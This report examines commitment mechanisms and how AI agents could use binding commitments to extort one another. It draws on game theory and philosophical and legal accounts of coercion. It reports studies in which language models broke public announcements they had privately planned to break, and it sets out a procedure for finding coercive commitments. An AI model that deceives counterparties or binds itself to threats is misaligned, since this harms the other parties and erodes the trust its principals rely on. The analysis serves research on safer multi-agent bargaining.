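# Non-aggression rules in commitment mechanisms: preventing extortion among AI agents

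## Background: games, threats and binding commitments

A commitment mechanism is any device or institution that lets an agent restrict its future actions in a way that others can see and the agent cannot undo. A legally enforceable contract comes close. Software offers stricter versions, such as programs on a public network that even their creator cannot stop. AI agents that trade and negotiate for people and companies could use such mechanisms heavily, because a binding promise lets two parties make a deal when neither has any other reason to trust the other.

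A device that can make promises binding can also make threats binding. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a broad survey, calls the ability to make believable commitments "dual-use" and lists extortion among the dangers. Extortion here means getting a concession by threatening a harm that the threatener would have no reason to inflict if threats were impossible. A non-aggression rule would be built into the commitment mechanism, which would refuse commitments that push other parties below a stated baseline (the outcome against which harm and benefit are judged), with exceptions such as self-defence, and accept all others. No standard theorem or existing system goes by that name. The idea draws on game theory, philosophy, law and research on bargaining between AI systems.

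### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory studies situations in which the best choice depends on what others will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry illustrates this with three bridges over a river. One is safe, one has a 10% risk of death from falling rocks, and one has a 20% risk of death from cobras. A lone traveller would take the safe bridge. The choice is harder for a fugitive whose armed pursuer is waiting on the far bank, because the pursuer will expect him to take the safe bridge and knows that he knows this.

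The fugitive and the pursuer are the players. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player likes an outcome, and a strategy is a complete plan for every turn the player might have. When outcomes depend on chance, players compare expected values, which they calculate by multiplying each possible payoff by its probability and adding the results. If getting across alive is worth 1 and dying is worth 0, the lone traveller's expected value is 0.9 for the rocky bridge and 0.8 for the cobra bridge.

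A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the others are doing. When every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and no player can gain by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but its outcome is not necessarily good. Some equilibria allow a Pareto improvement, which is a change that would make at least one player better off and none worse off.

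When players move in turn and can see each other's moves, the result can be predicted by backward induction. Start at the last move and work out what the player there would choose, then step back to the previous move and work out what that player would choose given what follows, and so on to the beginning. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) explain in *Game theory on the blockchain* that this yields a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies form an equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. Those unreached points matter for threats, because a threat describes what its maker will do at a point the maker hopes never to reach. If carrying out the threat would then be against the maker's own interest, backward induction rules it out as a bluff. A threat or promise is credible when others have good reason to believe that its maker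 will go through with it.

In bargaining, the disagreement point is what each party gets if the talks fail. John Nash showed in 1950 that the terms of a bargain depend on it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the seller of a house can charge more if she knows that the buyer's furniture is about to arrive by boat and that without a deal he will have nowhere to put it. The buyer's own shipping arrangements put him in this weak position, but one party can also use a credible threat to worsen another's disagreement point.

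### The coin game

Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, give a very small example. Agent 2 has a coin and can keep it or hand it to agent 1. Agent 1 can then trigger nuclear annihilation. For both agents, having the coin is worth 1, not having it is worth 0, and annihilation is far worse than either.

Suppose first that neither agent can bind itself. If agent 2 keeps the coin, agent 1 must choose between a payoff of 0 and annihilation, and it prefers 0. Even if agent 1 announced beforehand that it would destroy everything, it has no reason to do so once agent 2 has kept the coin. Agent 2 can predict this, so it keeps the coin. The payoffs are 0 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2.

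Now suppose that before play starts, agent 1 deploys a program that it cannot recall and that agent 2 can read. The program triggers annihilation unless agent 1 receives the coin. Agent 2 prefers a payoff of 0 to annihilation, so it hands over the coin, and the payoffs become 1 for agent 1 and 0 for agent 2. Agent 1 doesn't need a second commitment not to trigger annihilation after it gets the coin, because it never wanted annihilation. If the threat works, annihilation never happens, and agent 1 gains exactly what agent 2 loses. If agent 2 doesn't notice the program, or has already committed to keeping the coin whatever happens, both agents lose everything.

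Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach describe the effect of such a program as a cut in the game tree, the diagram of all possible sequences of moves. Agent 1 has removed one of its own branches, the one where it loses the coin and does nothing. Having fewer options helps Agent 1 because another player is watching and will adjust. It would not help a player alone against nature. The economist Thomas Schelling worked this out in the 1950s while studying the arms race. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2005) on his award credits him with explaining why a party may gain by limiting or worsening its own options, "literally to burn one's bridges", and notes that Reinhard Selten later formalized the idea of a credible threat.

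Some commitments with this structure are defensive. Landis and Schwartzbach also discuss the letters of last resort, in which each new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government. Retaliation at that stage would save nobody, so backward induction rules it out, and a letter that orders it deters an attacker only if the commanders will obey. Like agent 1's program, the letter threatens pointless destruction to change what someone else does, but its purpose is to prevent an attack, whereas agent 1 wants to take someone else's coin. A mechanism that refused every commitment to do harm would block this kind of deterrence as well as extortion.

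### Kinds of commitment

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) classifies commitments in two ways, and both matter for any rule about which commitments to allow.

Commitments can be unconditional or conditional. An unconditional commitment fixes an action regardless of what anyone else does. The standard example, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats, is the driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window, leaving the oncoming driver to swerve or crash. A conditional commitment fixes a response to each thing the other party might do, as agent 1's program does. Dafoe and colleagues consider conditional commitments harder to construct but much more powerful, and illustrate them mainly with the Prisoner's Dilemma.

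In that game each of two players can cooperate or defect. Here are conventional payoffs for a version in which they move in turn, with the first mover's payoff written first:

| | Second mover cooperates | Second mover defects |
|---|---|---|
| First mover cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First mover defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Backward induction shows that both players defect. The second mover gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating if the first mover has cooperated, and 1 rather than 0 if the first mover has defected, so it defects either way. The first mover therefore expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and defects as well. Both end up with 1, although both could have had 3 by cooperating. Talking beforehand does not help, because the second mover still gains by defecting when its turn comes.

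Suppose instead that the second mover can bind itself, visibly and in advance, to copy whatever the first mover does. The first mover now gets 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates and both get 3. The second mover has given up the chance to get 5 by defecting against a cooperator, but it loses nothing by this, because no sensible first mover would have cooperated without the commitment. An unconditional commitment to cooperate would not have worked, because the first mover would have defected and taken 5.

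Players can also make binding commitments without taking turns. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) analyses games in which all players submit binding "reaction functions", rules that state what a player will do for each thing the others might do. With two players and two actions, there are only four such rules: always cooperate, always defect, match the other player, or do the opposite. If both players submit "match", mutual cooperation and mutual defection are each consistent with the rules. The model assumes that players go by the outcome they prefer, which in this game is mutual cooperation for both, and the cooperative result depends on that assumption. Submitting "match" is also safe, because it guarantees a player at least 1, the payoff from mutual defection.

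Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish unilateral commitments, which an agent can make alone, from multilateral ones, which take effect only when several parties consent. Legal contracts are the usual example of a multilateral commitment. The distinction is not sharp, because a set of unilateral conditional commitments can add up to an agreement. For example, under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each participating US state binds itself to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, on condition that enough other states do the same.

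A mechanism that required everyone's consent to a commitment would forbid deterrence along with extortion. Agent 2 would never have agreed to agent 1's program, and no would-be attacker would consent to a letter of last resort. The mechanism would still allow the commitment in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the first mover would happily agree to have its move copied.

### What could bind an AI agent

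An announcement alone does not bind an agent to act on it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three frontier language models play six games over ten rounds. In each round the models planned in private, announced an action in public, and then acted. When a model departed from its announcement, it had usually already planned to do so in private, in over 90% of cases in the conditions with the most deception. The same model could keep every announcement in one game and break nearly all of them in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk, the game theorist's term for statements that nobody can enforce, which led to payoff gaps from the first round onward. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) likewise found that frontier models readily broke public promises in one-shot games when doing so raised their payoffs. The experimenters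 assigned those promises, so the result is somewhat weaker evidence about promises that a model makes for itself.

Agents could make commitments stronger than words by letting the other side inspect their source code. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe the classic construction, which Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004. Each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma submits a program that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one. However, the program also defects against a friendly program that differs from it by one character. DiGiovanni and Clifton thought the AI systems of 2023 were not yet capable of this kind of commitment. By the end of 2025, language-model agents in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source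 Games* (2025) were submitting readable programs as their moves, adapting them to their opponents' code and reaching approximate equilibria.

A short program is readable, though, unlike the neural network that wrote it. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, doubts that large learned systems will be able to read one another at all, and points out that no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain. Leskelä's alternatives include a much more powerful arbitrator that vouches for everyone, and chains of trust in which A believes C because B, whom A can read, believes C. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that someone may modify the code after the inspection.

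Smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly), address that worry directly. Anyone can read them, and Gudmundsson and Hougaard stress that they cannot change once deployed. They are best at controlling money, so in practice they are used with escrow, where a third party or a program holds a deposit until some condition is met. In Gudmundsson and Hougaard's sketch, each player locks up a deposit along with its reaction function, and a coordinating contract finds an outcome consistent with all the functions, makes the payments and returns what is left. The details of such a scheme can determine whether it invites abuse. Landis and Schwartzbach compared two published escrow mechanisms for online sales and found that in one of them, a seller with the power to commit could force a buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that had arrived,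 and so lose the buyer's deposit, while the other mechanism was immune.

Training is the least explored possibility. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) mentions that people might reprogram their agents' preferences. In the coin game, an owner could train agent 1 to want annihilation whenever it fails to get the coin. This would change the payoffs but not the options, and agent 2 would have just as much reason to give in, provided it could check what the training had done. Handing a decision to an AI agent may itself work as a commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* observes that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to give up their ability to do so.

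A separate problem is whether a commitment mechanism can accept the second mover's promise to copy and refuse agent 1's threat to destroy. As they stand, devices that can enforce the promise could generally enforce the threat too. Both commitments are unilateral and conditional, both penalize the choice their maker dislikes, and both leave their maker better off. They differ in their effect on the other party, whose payoff rises from 1 to 3 under the promise in the Prisoner's Dilemma and falls from 1 to 0 under the threat in the coin game.

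## What separates extortion from warnings, offers and hard bargaining

Saying that the program in the coin game harms agent 2 assumes that agent 2 would otherwise have kept the coin and had a right to keep it. If agent 2 had stolen the coin from agent 1 the day before, the same program with the same payoffs would be an extreme way to recover stolen property. Philosophers, lawyers and decision theorists have proposed several tests for telling extortion from warnings, offers and hard bargaining. Most compare the target's situation with some alternative, but their proponents disagree about which alternative to use.

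### Nozick's baseline: what is expected or what is owed

Most modern work starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of his account, P coerces Q when P wants to keep Q from doing something and credibly tells Q that P will impose a bad consequence if Q does it, and Q refrains partly for that reason.

An ordinary offer has the same logical form as a threat. In both, P will bring about some consequence if and only if Q does a certain thing. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. Nozick separated the two with a baseline. Refusing a threat leaves the target worse off than the baseline, while refusing an offer does not. A robber is making a threat because a passer-by who refuses gets hurt, which does not normally happen to people who keep their wallets. A travel salesman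 is making an offer because a customer who refuses gets no holiday, which is normal for people who have not paid for one.

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", where "expected" can mean either predicted or morally required. Kiener's *Coercion* quotes an example from Nozick in which the two meanings give different answers. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day he says he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave does A. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, because the slave can only gain, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because refusing leaves him worse off. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer the moral one, so the owner is threatening him.

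All three choices of baseline have problems. If the baseline is what people can predict, a party that regularly mistreats others can later sell them relief, as the slave owner does. Ordinary price increases are also a problem. The ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) gives Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices, which leaves his customers worse off than before even though he is only making them a poorer offer.

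Nozick appealed to the recipient's preferences to settle cases where the two baselines diverge, and Michael Gorr argued that those preferences should then settle all the other cases too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that workers would like to be paid for nothing, so on Gorr's view an employer who threatens to fire shirkers would be coercing them. Gorr accepted at least one such result. According to its *Notes to Coercion*, if Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith proposes to stop for a fee, Gorr would call the proposal coercive.

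In his 1987 book on coercion, Alan Wertheimer defines threats by what people owe each other. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, which often means that the proposer would be violating the recipient's rights. The threat coerces only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in. This account gives sensible answers about the slave, the merchant and the shirker. Kiener reports a standard objection that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing someone, even if legitimately. This objection matters less for a rule against extortion, which ought to allow legitimate force anyway. The bigger drawback is that nobody can apply Wertheimer's test without first knowing who has a right to what.

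David Zimmerman wanted a baseline that needed no moral judgement, so he looked at how the recipient came to be in a weak position. An employer offers a destitute man on an island a job that pays barely enough to live on. If the employer merely found him there, the job improves his situation and the offer is not coercive. If the employer has been stopping people from building boats, Zimmerman compares the job with what the man could have had on the mainland and calls the offer coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the coercion lies in blocking the boats and that the job offer merely takes advantage of it. On either reading, a mechanism that examined only the job offer would miss the coercion.

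### Threatening to do something wrong

A simpler idea is that a threat is wrong exactly when the threatened act would be wrong. *On the Moral Objection to Coercion* (White, 2017) supports this with two pairs of cases. A supervisor may threaten to fire an employee who hands in reports late, but may not threaten to slash his tyres, even if the employee would much rather lose the tyres than the job. A private investigator may refuse to look for stolen jewels unless paid $1,000, but a police detective may not. The demand is the same within each pair, and only the threatened act differs.

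However, some threats are wrong even though the threatened act is not. Blackmailers often threaten to reveal information that they would be free to reveal. In another of White's examples, a writer threatens to destroy the only copy of his own manuscript unless someone agrees to go out with him. He has every right to destroy it, but the threat is still objectionable. White concludes that threatening a wrongful act is presumptively wrong, but that other threats can be wrong too. His explanation is that someone who threatens an assault makes the victim responsible for preventing it, and the victim should not have to bear that responsibility.

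Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, doubts even the presumption. Threatening to pick someone's pocket looks largely pointless, because the target will guard the pocket, and it is not clear that the threat wrongs anyone. Anderson thinks the wrong in a threat comes from the power behind it, which the target cannot easily evade or resist. In his contrasting example of a warning, L learns that N plans to beat up M and tells M. This may put M under a great deal of pressure, but L only reports a danger that already exists, whereas a threatener creates one. An agent that binds itself to do harm it would not otherwise have done also creates a danger, however neutrally it announces the commitment.

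### Elhauge's contrived threats

In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, the law professor Elhauge (2016) turns a similar distinction into a legal test. A threat is contrived if the threatened action would not have happened if nobody could have made the threat. If the action would have happened anyway, the message is an uncontrived warning. Elhauge presents this as a factual question that needs no moral baseline.

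Suppose a supplier has agreed to deliver a part for $100 and now refuses to deliver it for less than $120. Its costs may have risen so much that it would rather break the contract and pay damages than deliver at the old price. A law that stopped it from saying so would hurt both sides, because the supplier would break the contract and a buyer willing to pay $120 would lose the chance to do so. But if the supplier would have delivered at $100 had it been unable to threaten, banning the threat gets the buyer its part at the agreed price.

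Elhauge argues that suppliers in general should want the ban, even though the supplier in the second version loses from it. If a change to the contract would raise the two sides' combined value, the supplier can get it by offering to share the gain. If the change would lower that value, buyers who foresee such demands will pay less for the contract or rely on it less. Some contrived threats will also fail, and carrying them out leaves both parties worse off.

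Elhauge applies the test mainly to the US Supreme Court's 2012 ruling on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Congress had threatened to end a state's existing Medicaid funding unless the state accepted an expansion of the programme. Elhauge reads Congress as preferring the expansion first, the existing programme second and no Medicaid last. Without the threat, Congress would have kept the existing programme, so the threat was contrived, and the Court struck it down. If Congress had preferred no Medicaid to the existing programme, the same words would have been a warning. The Court let Congress withhold the new money from states that refused to expand, which fits the test because Congress would not have offered that money without the expansion.

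A contrived threat need not be a bluff. Elhauge notes that people can take on commitments, debts or costs that make them more likely to carry out a threat, and he still counts the threat as contrived if they did so only so that they could threaten someone. He criticizes Thomas Schelling's definition, under which a statement is a warning if, just before making it, the speaker already had an interest in doing the threatened thing. By that standard, the owner who trains agent 1 to want annihilation whenever it fails to get the coin has turned a threat into a warning. Elhauge would look further back, to what the owner would have done if threats had been impossible.

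The slave case is awkward for Elhauge because the owner would have beaten the slave anyway, which makes the owner's proposal an uncontrived warning. Elhauge's answer to such cases is that banning the warning would not stop the beating and would remove the slave's option of avoiding it, so the law should punish the beating instead. This is a good reply if the question is which messages to ban, but it depends on another rule that forbids the beating. Elhauge explicitly limits his test to threats of otherwise lawful action and leaves the rest to other parts of the law. A commitment mechanism that relied on the test would likewise need a separate list of forbidden acts.

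### Threats that depend on a response

Some decision theorists, including people who study bargaining between AI systems, use the word "threat" for an action that an agent would take only because it expects the target to respond. An action is not a threat if the agent would still take it knowing that the target would not change its behaviour. A company that builds a road through someone's house because that is the cheapest route harms the owner without threatening anyone. If the company chose the route because the owner would pay to have the road moved, it is making a threat.

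Agent 2 benefits if everyone knows that it never gives in to programs like agent 1's, because then nobody has a reason to deploy one. By contrast, a customer known never to buy anything would only lose chances to trade.

This usually gives the same answer as Elhauge's test, since an agent that cannot threaten and an agent whose target cannot respond both have nothing to gain from a costly threat. The two tests can give different answers when nobody announces a threat. In an example from *Implicit extortion*, M asks T for $100 every day and launches a costly cyberattack on any day when T does not pay. A person would recognize this as extortion, but a simple learning algorithm might only notice that paying works best. In a subtler version, M runs a smear campaign whenever T changes its product, and T may conclude that customers dislike change. M never has to state a threat, but its attacks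 depend on T's response, so they are threats in the decision-theoretic sense.

The essay *extortion and trade negotiations* lays out the structure as a sequence of moves. The extorter can leave things as they are, which is the default, or make a threat. The victim then surrenders or resists, and if the victim resists, the extorter carries out the threat or backs down. For this to be extortion, four things must hold:

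- The victim's surrender is the best outcome for the extorter.
- The victim prefers the default to surrendering.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than backing down, and worse than the default.
- If the extorter carries out the threat, the victim ends up worse off than at the default.

The coin game meets all four conditions, with "agent 2 keeps the coin" as the default. A seller's threat to walk away does not meet the last one, because without a deal the buyer is back at the default. *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that extortion and bargaining over gains from trade have equivalent payoff structures. In both, the parties negotiate over a payment that saves them from a worse outcome.

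The distinction therefore depends heavily on the default, which can be hard to agree on, as *extortion and trade negotiations* shows with examples. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be no nuclear missiles in Cuba, while the Soviets took it to be that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. If two people are negotiating to exchange food for water and both will die without a deal, it is unclear whether "both die" should count as the default, since neither would choose it.

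Even with an agreed default, the decision-theoretic definition produces some odd results. Bandits might demand half of a village's grain and, if refused, kill the villagers and take all of it. If the bandits would really gain by attacking, they are not making a threat in this technical sense, and a village that never gives in to threats has no reason to refuse them. Bandits who would rather not fight therefore have a good reason to appear eager to attack.

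The definition can also be too broad. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split $10 and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the responder announces that it will refuse a 9:1 split. Refusing that offer would cost the responder $1 and the proposer $9, so the policy's only purpose is to change what the proposer offers. The definition therefore counts it as a threat, although many people would call it standing up for oneself.

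One way to distinguish the responder's policy from extortion is to ask whether the outcome is socially optimal when the other player makes its best response. If the responder refuses anything less than an even split, the proposer's best response is to offer 5:5, which is a good outcome. Agent 2's best response to agent 1's program is to hand over the coin.

But handing over the coin wastes nothing, since agent 1 gains what agent 2 loses. If "socially optimal" means only that nothing goes to waste, the extortion passes the test. So does a responder's demand for $9 of the $10, since the proposer's best response is to offer $9 and keep $1. To reject these policies, the test must include a view of how the players should share the gains, and its verdicts depend mostly on that view. People who think bargaining power determines what is fair could even approve of giving a powerless party nothing.

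*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* raises a further objection. A target may want to ignore what the threatener does, so that threatening it is pointless, but the threatener has the same kind of reason to ignore how the target responds, since that would make resistance pointless. At first sight the two face the same decision problem, so it is hard to determine from decision theory alone which of them should give way.

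### Punishment and retaliation

Deterrence is a difficult case for both Elhauge's test and the decision-theoretic one. The threat in a letter of last resort is contrived and depends entirely on the attacker's response, so it falls in the same class as a ransom demand under both tests.

*Threats and Preemptive Practices* (Finkelstein, 1999) studies cases where it may be legitimate to threaten a harm that would not be justified on its own merits, such as when a police officer threatens to shoot a fleeing suspect. Some philosophers hold that it is wrong to intend something that it would be wrong to do, which would rule out most such threats. At the other extreme, Larry Alexander held that it is enough that the act to be deterred is wrong and that the wrongdoer has had notice of the harm. He reasoned that if someone may threaten a harm to stop a wrongful act, they may build a machine that inflicts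 it automatically, and if they may build the machine, they may also inflict the harm by hand.

By this reasoning, as Alexander accepted, a town could set up a machine gun to fire at anyone who trespassed on the courthouse lawn, provided that it publicized the gun well enough. Finkelstein thinks that imagining a machine avoids the hard question, because its owner chooses once, in advance, and never has to decide whether to harm someone after the threat has failed. Smart contracts make such machines real, so an exemption for deterrence that required only a wrongful act and fair notice would allow the automated equivalent of the courthouse gun. The exemption would also need some limit on the amount of harm.

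### Six cases

The table applies the tests to six cases. The tests for contrived and response-dependent threats share a column because they give the same results here. Elhauge would leave out the kidnapper, who threatens something illegal, and the state wherever it can compel people without their agreement. The verdicts are this report's own and are not taken from the sources of the tests.

| Case | Worse than expected? | Worse than owed? | Contrived or response-dependent? | Is the best response socially optimal? |
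|---|---|---|---|---|
| A kidnapper demands a ransom | Threat | Threat | Threat, if killing the hostage gains the kidnapper nothing | Threat, if taking the ransom counts as unfair |
| A seller walks away from a low bid | Not a threat | Not a threat | Threat only if the seller would otherwise have taken the bid | Not a threat, if the final price is fair |
| A responder refuses a 9:1 split | Threat, if responders usually accept | Not a threat, unless the proposer has a right to the 9 | Threat | Not a threat, if an even split is fair |
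| A factory takes payment not to pollute | Offer, if it already pollutes | Threat, if the neighbours have a right to clean air | Threat only if it would not otherwise pollute | Offer, if clean air is worth the cost and the neighbours should pay |
| A state fines tax evaders | Not a threat where fines are routine | Not a threat, if people owe the tax | Threat, if it fines people only to deter evasion | Not a threat, if the taxes are fair and well spent |
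| A victim retaliates against an attacker | Threat, if attackers usually escape | Not a threat, if the response is proportionate | Threat, if retaliation can no longer stop the attack | Not a threat, if it keeps a fair peace |

Whether a proposal is an offer or extortion can depend on facts that an outsider cannot see. A factory might propose to stop polluting if its neighbours pay a fee. This is an offer if the factory pollutes because clean production costs more, but extortion if it installed a dirty process in order to collect the fee, even though the pollution and the fee could be the same in both cases.

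### What a machine could check

Language models can already sort messages by their wording. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), a model labels a message as a threat if the sender signals that it will worsen the other side's bargaining position unless that side changes course. "Lower your claim, or we will raise ours further" is one example. A remark that the talks may fail counts only if the sender uses it as leverage. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) prompts a model to look for extortion between agents and to ignore dangers such as earthquakes.

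Filters like these could catch crude extortion, but Elhauge is right that the wording does not determine whether a message is a threat or a warning. A company that tells a supplier to cut its prices by 5% or lose the company's business is giving a warning if it has found a cheaper supplier, but may be making a contrived threat if it has not. The smear campaign against T involves no message, so there is no wording to check.

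A machine could apply Elhauge's test more directly when it knows the game and the payoffs. It would use backward induction to find what the agent would do without a commitment, then compare that with what the commitment orders. In the coin game, it would compare doing nothing with annihilation. The response baseline is what agent 2 would get from an uncommitted agent 1, and a rule can state the comparison as an inequality between payoffs. The calculation requires no theory of rights, but it does require agents to report their payoffs honestly. An agent that wants its threat to pass the test has a reason to claim that it would enjoy carrying it out, or to have itself trained so that the claim is true. If it has been trained this way, the mechanism would need to know what it wanted before the training and why it was trained.

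A machine can also work out the expected baseline from good records of how parties usually behave. But an agent could behave badly for a while to lower the baseline, then demand something in return for stopping.

The other two tests need a prior view of rights or fairness, which somebody would have to supply. A rough view may be enough for some purposes. *extortion and trade negotiations* argues that having a known default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust to it. A ledger that records who owns each coin is a workable default for disputes about coins, but it doesn't record whether a factory may pollute or which side started a fight. A mechanism that banned all contrived threats would treat the retaliating victim and the kidnapper alike. To exempt the victim, the mechanism needs a rule that counts the original attack as a wrong.

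## How the power to commit makes extortion possible

In *Commitment and Extortion*, Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007) studied what players can achieve by making binding commitments, one after another, before a game starts. They call it extortion when each player makes the commitment that is best for it, given the commitments already in place. This is much broader than the ordinary meaning, since it covers both the threat in the coin game and the promise to copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which helps both players. "Optimal commitment" is a less loaded name.

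### A threat in a two-by-two game

Their main example has two players, Row and Column. Row's payoff comes first:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Without commitments, Column does better by playing left, whatever Row does. Row can foresee this, so it plays top and gets 2 rather than 1. Column also gets 2.

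Column prefers the bottom left outcome, which gives it 3, but can't bring it about by committing to a single column. Row plays top if Column commits to left, and plays bottom if Column commits to right, which gives Row 3 and Column 1. Committing to a lottery works slightly better. If Column commits to playing left with a probability of three quarters, Row expects 1.5 from either row, and Column expects 2.5 if Row breaks the tie by playing bottom.

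Now suppose Column can make a conditional commitment. It binds itself to play right if Row plays top, and left if Row plays bottom. Row now gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so it plays bottom, and the payoffs change from (2, 2) to (1, 3). Without the commitment, the threat to play right would be a bluff, because once Row had played top, Column would lose 2 by carrying it out.

This is extortion in the ordinary sense too, since Row gives up 1 to avoid a harm that Column would otherwise have no reason to inflict. Column could not profit by paying Row for the same concession. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study players who can commit to both an action and payments that depend on the outcome. If Column committed to left and paid Row to play bottom, it would have to cover the 1 that Row loses by giving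 up top, which would leave Column with the 2 it had at the start. The payoffs add up to 4 in both outcomes, so Column can gain only if Row loses.

### Finding the best commitment

For two players, Harrenstein and colleagues give a simple procedure for finding the best conditional commitment:

1. Take the outcome that the committing player likes best, and promise to play its part in that outcome.
2. For every other action the target might take, commit to the response that leaves the target with the least.
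3. If none of those other actions now gives the target more than the promised outcome does, stop. The commitment works.
4. Otherwise, take the committing player's next-best outcome and go back to step 2.

In the game above, the procedure stops on the first pass because Column's favourite outcome gives Row 1, while the harshest response to top gives Row 0.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the procedure takes two passes. The second mover's best outcome is to defect while the first mover cooperates, which leaves the first mover with 0. Committing to this fails because the first mover can get at least 1 by defecting. The next-best outcome is mutual cooperation, which gives the first mover 3. The second mover can secure this by promising to copy the first mover's move, since defecting would then leave the first mover with only 1.

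The same search produces a threat in one game and a promise in the other because it never compares the target's outcome with what the target would have had without any commitment. A non-aggression rule would have to add that comparison.

Harrenstein and colleagues also prove that every game has an optimal commitment whose outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome is better for some player and worse for none. If there were such an outcome, the players could promise it instead and keep all their threats, which would still work because complying would be at least as attractive as before. Successful extortion therefore need not waste anything. Efficiency does not protect Row, however, because (2, 2) and (1, 3) are both efficient.

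### Who commits first

In a two-player game with conditional commitments, a player never does worse by committing first than by committing second. Suppose Row would get some outcome by committing second. Row can instead commit first to play its part in that outcome if Column does the same, and to punish Column otherwise. This could fail only if Column had an action that guaranteed it something better whatever Row did, but then Column would have used that action when committing first. The result depends on the commitments being conditional, since in rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits first to rock unconditionally loses to paper.

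In the two-by-two game, Row can protect itself by committing first. If it commits to playing top, Column's best reply is left, and both get 2.

With three players, committing first can be a disadvantage. In another of the paper's games, Row and Column are joined by a third player, Matrix, whose interests are identical to Row's. If Row plays top, Column plays left and Matrix plays right, Row and Matrix get 2 each and Column gets 1. If Matrix plays left instead, Column still gets 1, but Row and Matrix get nothing. Column prefers that Row play bottom while it plays right, because Column then gets 2 and the others get 1 each, whatever Matrix does. Under any other combination, all three get nothing.

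If Matrix commits first, Column second and Row last, Matrix cannot threaten Column, because nothing Matrix does changes Column's payoff. Column commits to playing right, Row settles for bottom, and Matrix gets 1. If Row commits first and Matrix last, Row can commit to playing top whatever happens. Column then gets 1 from playing left and 0 from playing right, so it plays left, and Matrix gets 2. Matrix does better by going last because its ally, Row, is then better placed to threaten Column.

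### Commitments about commitments

So far, players have responded only to each other's actions. They become more powerful if they can respond to each other's commitments. Harrenstein and colleagues show this with another three-player game, with payoffs in the order Row, Column, Matrix:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row top, Matrix left | 1, 4, 0 | 1, 4, 0 |
| Row top, Matrix right | 4, 1, 1 | 4, 0, 0 |
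| Row bottom, Matrix either | 3, 3, 2 | 0, 0, 2 |

Matrix commits first, then Column, then Row. Matrix wants Row to play bottom, because Matrix can get 2 only if Row does. If Matrix commits to playing right when Row plays top, Row plays top and gets 4. If Matrix commits to playing left when Row plays top, Column can threaten to play right unless Row plays top. Row then gets 1 from top and 0 from bottom, so it plays top and Matrix gets nothing. With ordinary conditional commitments, Matrix can't get more than 1.

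Now suppose Matrix can make its commitment depend on Column's. Matrix commits to play right if Column has made its threat and Row plays top, and to play left otherwise. If Column makes the threat, Row plays top and gets 4, while Column gets at most 1. If Column doesn't make the threat, Row prefers bottom, and the payoffs are 3, 3 and 2. Matrix's commitment therefore deters Column from making the threat, because doing so would leave it worse off.

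Commitments of this kind can also undermine deterrence. Landis and Schwartzbach describe a variant of the British letters of last resort in which an enemy has already ordered its submarines to attack if the letter calls for retaliation, and its spies are certain to read the letter. The prime minister must then either order retaliation and trigger the attack or forbid it and leave the country defenceless. A prime minister who could commit before the enemy might instead announce that the country will strike first unless the enemy also renounces retaliation. A ban on all commitments about commitments would prevent the enemy's order, but it would also remove Matrix's protection against Column.

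### Smart contracts as cuts in a game tree

Landis and Schwartzbach build on Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's model, in which smart contracts are cuts that remove moves from the game tree. A cut must leave the player at least one move at every point, and it cannot depend on information the player will not have at its turn. A contract that removes nothing is equivalent to no contract. To find the equilibrium, one adds an opening move at which the player chooses among all possible cuts, then solves the larger tree by backward induction.

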